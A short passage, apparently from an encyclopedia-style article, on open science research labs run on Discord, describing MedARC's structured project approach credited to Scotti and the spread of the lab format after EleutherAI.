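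The extra structure is meant to address problems that EleutherAI also had. In *How to structure open science collaborations online*, Scotti warns that organizers can waste time training people who then disappear, and that newcomers may be unable to tell from the chat how a project is going. Scotti had used a more structured approach for two papers that major conferences accepted, and MedARC then introduced it for all projects on its server.

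By 2025 these labs were common enough that *On open science research labs on Discord* treated them as a separate category from study groups, hackathons and servers where professionals chat about their field. Someone starting a lab today could learn the format from any existing lab, so each new one makes EleutherAI's influence harder to trace.
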